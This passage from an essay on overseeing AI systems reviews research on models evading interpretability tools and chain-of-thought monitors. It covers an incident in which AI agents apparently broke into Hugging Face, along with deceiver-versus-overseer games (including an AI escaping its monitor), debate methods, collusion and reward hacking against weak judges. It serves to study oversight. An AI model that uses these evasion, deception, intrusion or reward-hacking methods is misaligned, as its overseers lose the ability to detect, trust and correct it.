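The translator starts as a copy of the suspect, so it is about as capable, which helps when the suspect is more intelligent than its overseers. But a copy of a dishonest model may be dishonest too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the translator may be honest even if the original model isn't, because training rewards it for giving a full account of the activation. They found little sign that the two copies were passing information in a private code, though they think much more training might eventually produce one. A model may also be unable to put some information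 into words, such as a planted trigger for its bad behaviour.

### Whether a model can affect what is read

Maclean couldn't edit the telegrams about him, but an AI model may be able to change the activity that these tools read, because the model produces that activity.

Gurnee and colleagues asked models to think about one thing while copying out a sentence about another. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list while the model copied a sentence about a painting. The target appeared in a substantial share of such trials, but almost never without an instruction, so models can put a concept on the list on purpose. The share tended to rise with model size. Larger models therefore seem to be better at this, which is a worrying trend if parity is going to disappear.

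Hiding a thought seems to be harder. A subject appeared less often when the researchers told models to ignore it than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Blunter instructions not to think of something worked even worse. In one experiment, the forbidden subject appeared on the list for Sonnet 4.5 in nearly every trial, and the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials. But the instructions named the subject, which may itself have brought it to mind. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, and a model that had practised might do better.

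A model might also not need to hide its thoughts. The lens mostly captures deliberate reasoning, and a model can do well-practised things without any sign of them on the list, just as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a bad habit that training reinforced often enough, and they do not claim that watching the lens would be enough.

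Developers can change the readings too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" then appeared on its list even when nobody interrupted. In a test where an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the new signals raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the cleaner reading reflected a real change in behaviour. If a developer trained a model until its readings looked clean, it would be harder to tell whether its behaviour had changed, because the training might have changed only the readings. It would be safer to keep at least one such tool out of training, as with the tests that developers hold back.

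### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is easier for overseers to use than the model's activations because it needs no translation. Models also solve hard problems better when they write out the steps, so one planning something complicated may have to write down its plan. But because the model writes the chain of thought itself, this evidence is less independent than its activations. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

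In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning that this source had become weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's report of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability means how well a reader of the model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

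In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows ability rather than inclination. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests. But earlier results on evaluation awareness make such tests less reassuring, and overseers check whether a model suspected a test partly by reading its written reasoning.

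OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the check should still work for elaborate plans. But as models improve, they can probably do more without writing anything down, so more tasks will count as needing little reasoning. In this respect, the usefulness of written reasoning as evidence depends heavily on the gap between model and overseer.

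A design choice could remove this source even if models became no more capable. Astra uses looped transformers, which run a model's activity through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Developers therefore have some control over how long this source lasts, whereas the Americans who read Venona depended on the Soviets not noticing their mistake.

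### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. It came to light when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Hugging Face didn't have to understand the agents' reasoning, or even know that they were AI agents, to notice that somebody had broken into its systems. Its account also didn't depend on OpenAI or on anything the agents wrote. The arrests in Moscow had alerted the CIA in much the same way, though the agency took years to find the culprit and OpenAI took only days.

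An organisation can therefore have far better access to its agents than any mole hunter had to a suspect and still learn what they did from someone else. Logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. A more capable intruder might also leave the victim fewer signs to notice, and some victims would have none. For example, an analyst at an intelligence agency would see no sign of tampering if an AI system there left certain reports out of her morning brief without telling her.

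## Experiments with a stronger deceiver and a weaker overseer

Researchers can put a weak AI model in charge of a strong one, swap either for another, and count how often the overseer wins. This lets them measure how detection changes as the gap in ability widens. They can't do that with espionage records, because nobody could choose how clever a mole would be.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiments with stronger deceivers and weaker overseers in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means people or models supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Engels and colleagues played 14 language models, from a small version of Llama 3.2 to a version of GPT-4o, against each other in four games between a deceiver and an overseer.

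### One rating for deceiving and another for overseeing

In each game, every model received two Elo ratings, one for each role. The usual chess formula then gives the overseer's chance of winning:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the deceiver's rating minus the overseer's. If the overseer is 400 points behind, 10^(D/400) is 10, so it wins one game in 11, or about 9%. It has a 24% chance of winning if it is 200 points behind, and a 1% chance if it is 800 behind.

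These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap in general ability doesn't have to produce a 400-point gap in a particular game, so they had to model how the two relate.

Their model has three phases. Below a certain level of general ability, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability. At a second, higher level, skill stops rising because the player has nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

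The overseer's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope of the middle phase. Suppose a game favours neither role and every 10 points of general ability add 5 points of skill at the game. An overseer 400 points behind in general ability is 200 behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. If every 10 points added 20, the overseer would be 800 behind and win 1% of the time. If both players have reached the upper plateau, the gap in general ability makes no difference. Secret random inspections are an example, because a concealer soon runs out of ways to improve his odds.

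Engels and colleagues tested the model on a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed the expected pattern, with a plateau once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was worse among the weaker models, possibly because Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like to read.

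### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify one hidden mafia member. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but detection improved faster than deception. In one game, a model playing a villager used an old method of mole hunting and asked itself how it would behave if it were the mafia. It concluded that it would be doing "exactly what I'm doing now". Mafia is hard even between equals because the mafia member can act just as a villager would.

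In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third, the judge, chose between them. The judge was the overseer and the debaters were the deceivers. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at making the judge choose wrongly. This is partly because one debater always defends the right answer, so stronger debaters make a better case for the truth as well as for the falsehood. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither the judge's nor the debaters' capability made much difference.

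In the code game, the deceiver had to alter a program so that it still passed its usual tests but failed in one case the deceiver had chosen. The overseer then had to decide whether anyone had tampered with it. Extra ability helped the deceiver much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced an altered program that worked at all. When the program did work, a stronger model's tampering was no more likely to escape notice than a weaker model's. Engels and colleagues add that much of the tampering would have been obvious to a person, so the game provides little evidence about flaws that a reader can't see.

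The last game, Wargames, was a role play about a fictional company close to building human-level AI. One model played the company's AI and tried to escape, while another played the monitor and tried to prevent it. The same Gemini model narrated every game, deciding what happened over five rounds and whether the AI had escaped. More capable models did better as the monitor but not as the escaping AI. Engels and colleagues suggest that the models all used similar strategies. The narrator may also be part of the explanation, since the AI would have gained nothing from a plan too clever for the narrator to appreciate. In 12% of the games the narrator introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate, which suggests that its imagination was limited.

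### Chains of overseers

An overseer too weak to check a system directly might check one slightly stronger than itself, then rely on that one to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The capability gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether a chain helps depends on whether the game favours the overseer to begin with. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The head start is the overseer's lead over a deceiver of equal general ability.

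| Overseer's head start | One link | Two links | Three links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

In an even contest, each extra link added to the chain makes the outcome worse. With a head start, a second link helps a little, but a third adds no further benefit at this gap size. Longer chains help when the gap is larger.

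Engels and colleagues then estimated how well chains would work in their four games, again with a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Effect of more ability on the deceiver | Effect of more ability on the overseer | Estimated success of the best chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Helped | Helped more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Almost none | Helped | 51.7% |
| Code | Helped a lot | Helped little | 10.0% |
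| Wargames | Almost none | Helped | 9.4% |

Each percentage is the estimated chance that every link holds, using whichever number of links from 1 to 20 works best. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from straight lines fitted to single games, without playing out the chains. They assumed that every model falls exactly on its line, that the lines never flatten, and that the links succeed or fail independently.

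A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so although the Debate figure is much higher than the rest, the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap. Wargames has the lowest figure even though extra ability helped only the monitor, so the monitors must have been weak to begin with.

### How far the lines can be extended

The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points. Even a chain starting with the weakest model would therefore have to end with one stronger than any in the experiment. The estimates depend on the trends continuing beyond the data, but the three-phase model predicts that they will eventually stop.

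The extrapolation may not hold in Mafia, because villagers can ignore the discussion and draw lots to decide whom to eliminate, which is their best strategy in the mathematical analysis of the game. If a game with five villagers and one mafia member starts at night, the mafia member removes one villager, and the first draw has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the mafia member. If it fails, another night leaves three players, and the second draw has a 1 in 3 chance. The villagers would win 47% of the time (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3), or 37.5% if the game starts with a day, however skilled the mafia member was.

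The 13.5% estimate is the best any chain can do, including a chain with a single link. The fitted lines therefore imply that villagers in Mafia facing a much more capable opponent would do worse than if they chose whom to eliminate at random. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win at the games other than Debate, which doesn't seem right for Mafia. The lines only describe how these models played, and an overseer who is being outwitted can sometimes switch to a method that doesn't depend on outwitting the opponent.

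A steeper line for overseers means that the overseer does better against the deceiver when both become more capable together. This offers people limited reassurance, because they won't become more capable as fast as the systems they oversee. They benefit only if they can hand oversight to a model they trust, which leaves the original problem of establishing that trust.

Other features of the games could bias the results in either direction. The deceivers lied because a prompt told them to, and their training had probably discouraged it (Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames). A model that had practised deception might do better. Engels and colleagues wanted to train models to deceive, but could not do so with most companies' models. The rules were also fixed, so no deceiver could win with a move the designers hadn't thought of. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current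 ones are far more capable. None of the tested models was superhuman in general, and no people played.

Engels and colleagues argue that the same method, applied to more realistic games, could eventually estimate the chance of controlling a superintelligence, which they don't claim to have measured. They also show how risk would accumulate if overseers had to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brought a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having it would fall below half at the seventh generation. The 10% figure doesn't come from the four games.

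### Other games with hidden roles

Several other groups have used such games to compare models as liars and as lie detectors. *WOLF* (2025) describes a consistent weakness in detection across earlier work. In the game *Hoodwinked*, GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor, but models were poor at noticing lies. A study of *Among Us* also found poor lie detection.

This and the Mafia result can both be true, because detection can improve faster than deception as models get better and still be the weaker skill at every level anyone has tested. The older studies concern how good models were at each role, while Engels and colleagues measured how quickly models improved.

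It also helps to divide oversight into separate skills. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a small version of Mafia with three roles: a mafia member who deceives, a detective who reveals what he knows, and a villager who must decide whom to believe. The researchers rated 10 models separately in each role. Those ratings predicted who would win in new combinations of models with 77% less error than a random baseline. The detective resembles the colleague who reported Ames's new wealth, because the information each provides helps only if somebody acts on it.

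These ratings are relative to the other models in the same tournament, so they can't show how models compare with people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier contest between models. One study did mix people and models, but everybody had to speak in turn, which may have suited the models better than ordinary conversation would. Researchers can avoid the problem with ratings by giving transcripts to an outside reader and asking who the mafia is. When Yoo and Kim did this with games between people, a language model identified the mafia significantly more often than chance. *Hidden in Plain Text* extends the method to games between models, using the same detector on human and artificial liars.

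### A weaker judge and two stronger debaters

Researchers have studied debate more than any other method for a weak overseer to supervise a strong system. They hope the overseer won't need to find a flaw itself if a second strong model is rewarded for pointing it out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 60% with no help to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for model judges. The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

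As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the debaters were stronger only because they had read the story. In mole-hunting terms, they had an information advantage but no reasoning advantage. The genuine quotations also gave judges evidence that a liar couldn't invent.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. Weaker judges did about as well by answering the question themselves, and the weakest did better that way. Debate still worked better than hearing from only one model. A judge who heard one model was about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong, while a judge who also heard an opponent noticed many more of the wrong answers. More capable debaters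 improved the judges' accuracy only slightly.

### What newer debate experiments add

Later work has begun to explain why debate helps in some cases and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with a setup that had no critic.

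| Debaters and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Did the critic help the judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 13% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 29% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | No |

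The critic helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps, so a large gap does not by itself make debate fail. In the pairings where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. With gpt-oss, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

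Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the puzzles differ from the programming problems in other ways. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism helped as much as a full debate, so an overseer may not have to follow a long argument between two systems cleverer than itself.

These judges were models, and people may behave differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19 in which people with mainstream beliefs became more accurate after reading a debate (from 64% to 71%) but less accurate after hearing a single AI adviser (from 63% to 56%).

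Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When groups combined their members' answers by weighted voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

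There were only two answers to choose from, so 58% is still not far above guessing. The starting figure was below 50% because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Khan's human judges did much better, but they had been trained and selected, and could rely on genuine quotations. It isn't clear how much each difference mattered, but the comparison gives no reason to think people can reliably judge an argument between stronger systems from the argument alone.

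Adversarial debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest overseers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the two advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

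Cooperation is dangerous if the models are scheming, because they could agree on a falsehood, as the Stasi's double agents could. Ordinary debate carries the same risk. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and two copies of one model may have the same hidden aim.

### Training against a weaker judge

In all of these debates, the models' abilities stayed fixed while the judge assessed them. Training a model on a judge's verdicts gives it many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses, so the gap between the two can widen during the experiment.

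In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to convince a smaller, fixed judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The model started slightly behind the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it. When it trained without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

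With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The model fooled a still weaker judge sooner, though letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

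The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The AI persuaders that beat champion debaters had also relied heavily on saying more. According to the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, a separate study by Wells and colleagues found that critics learned to win with spurious objections even while the solutions improved.

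Kenton's team solved the problem by penalising objections longer than a fixed limit of up to 150 words. They had the correct answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong and see that the limit was necessary. The limit also has a drawback that is likely to grow as the work gets harder, since a critic that has found a subtle flaw may need more than 150 words to explain it to a judge who couldn't have found it alone.
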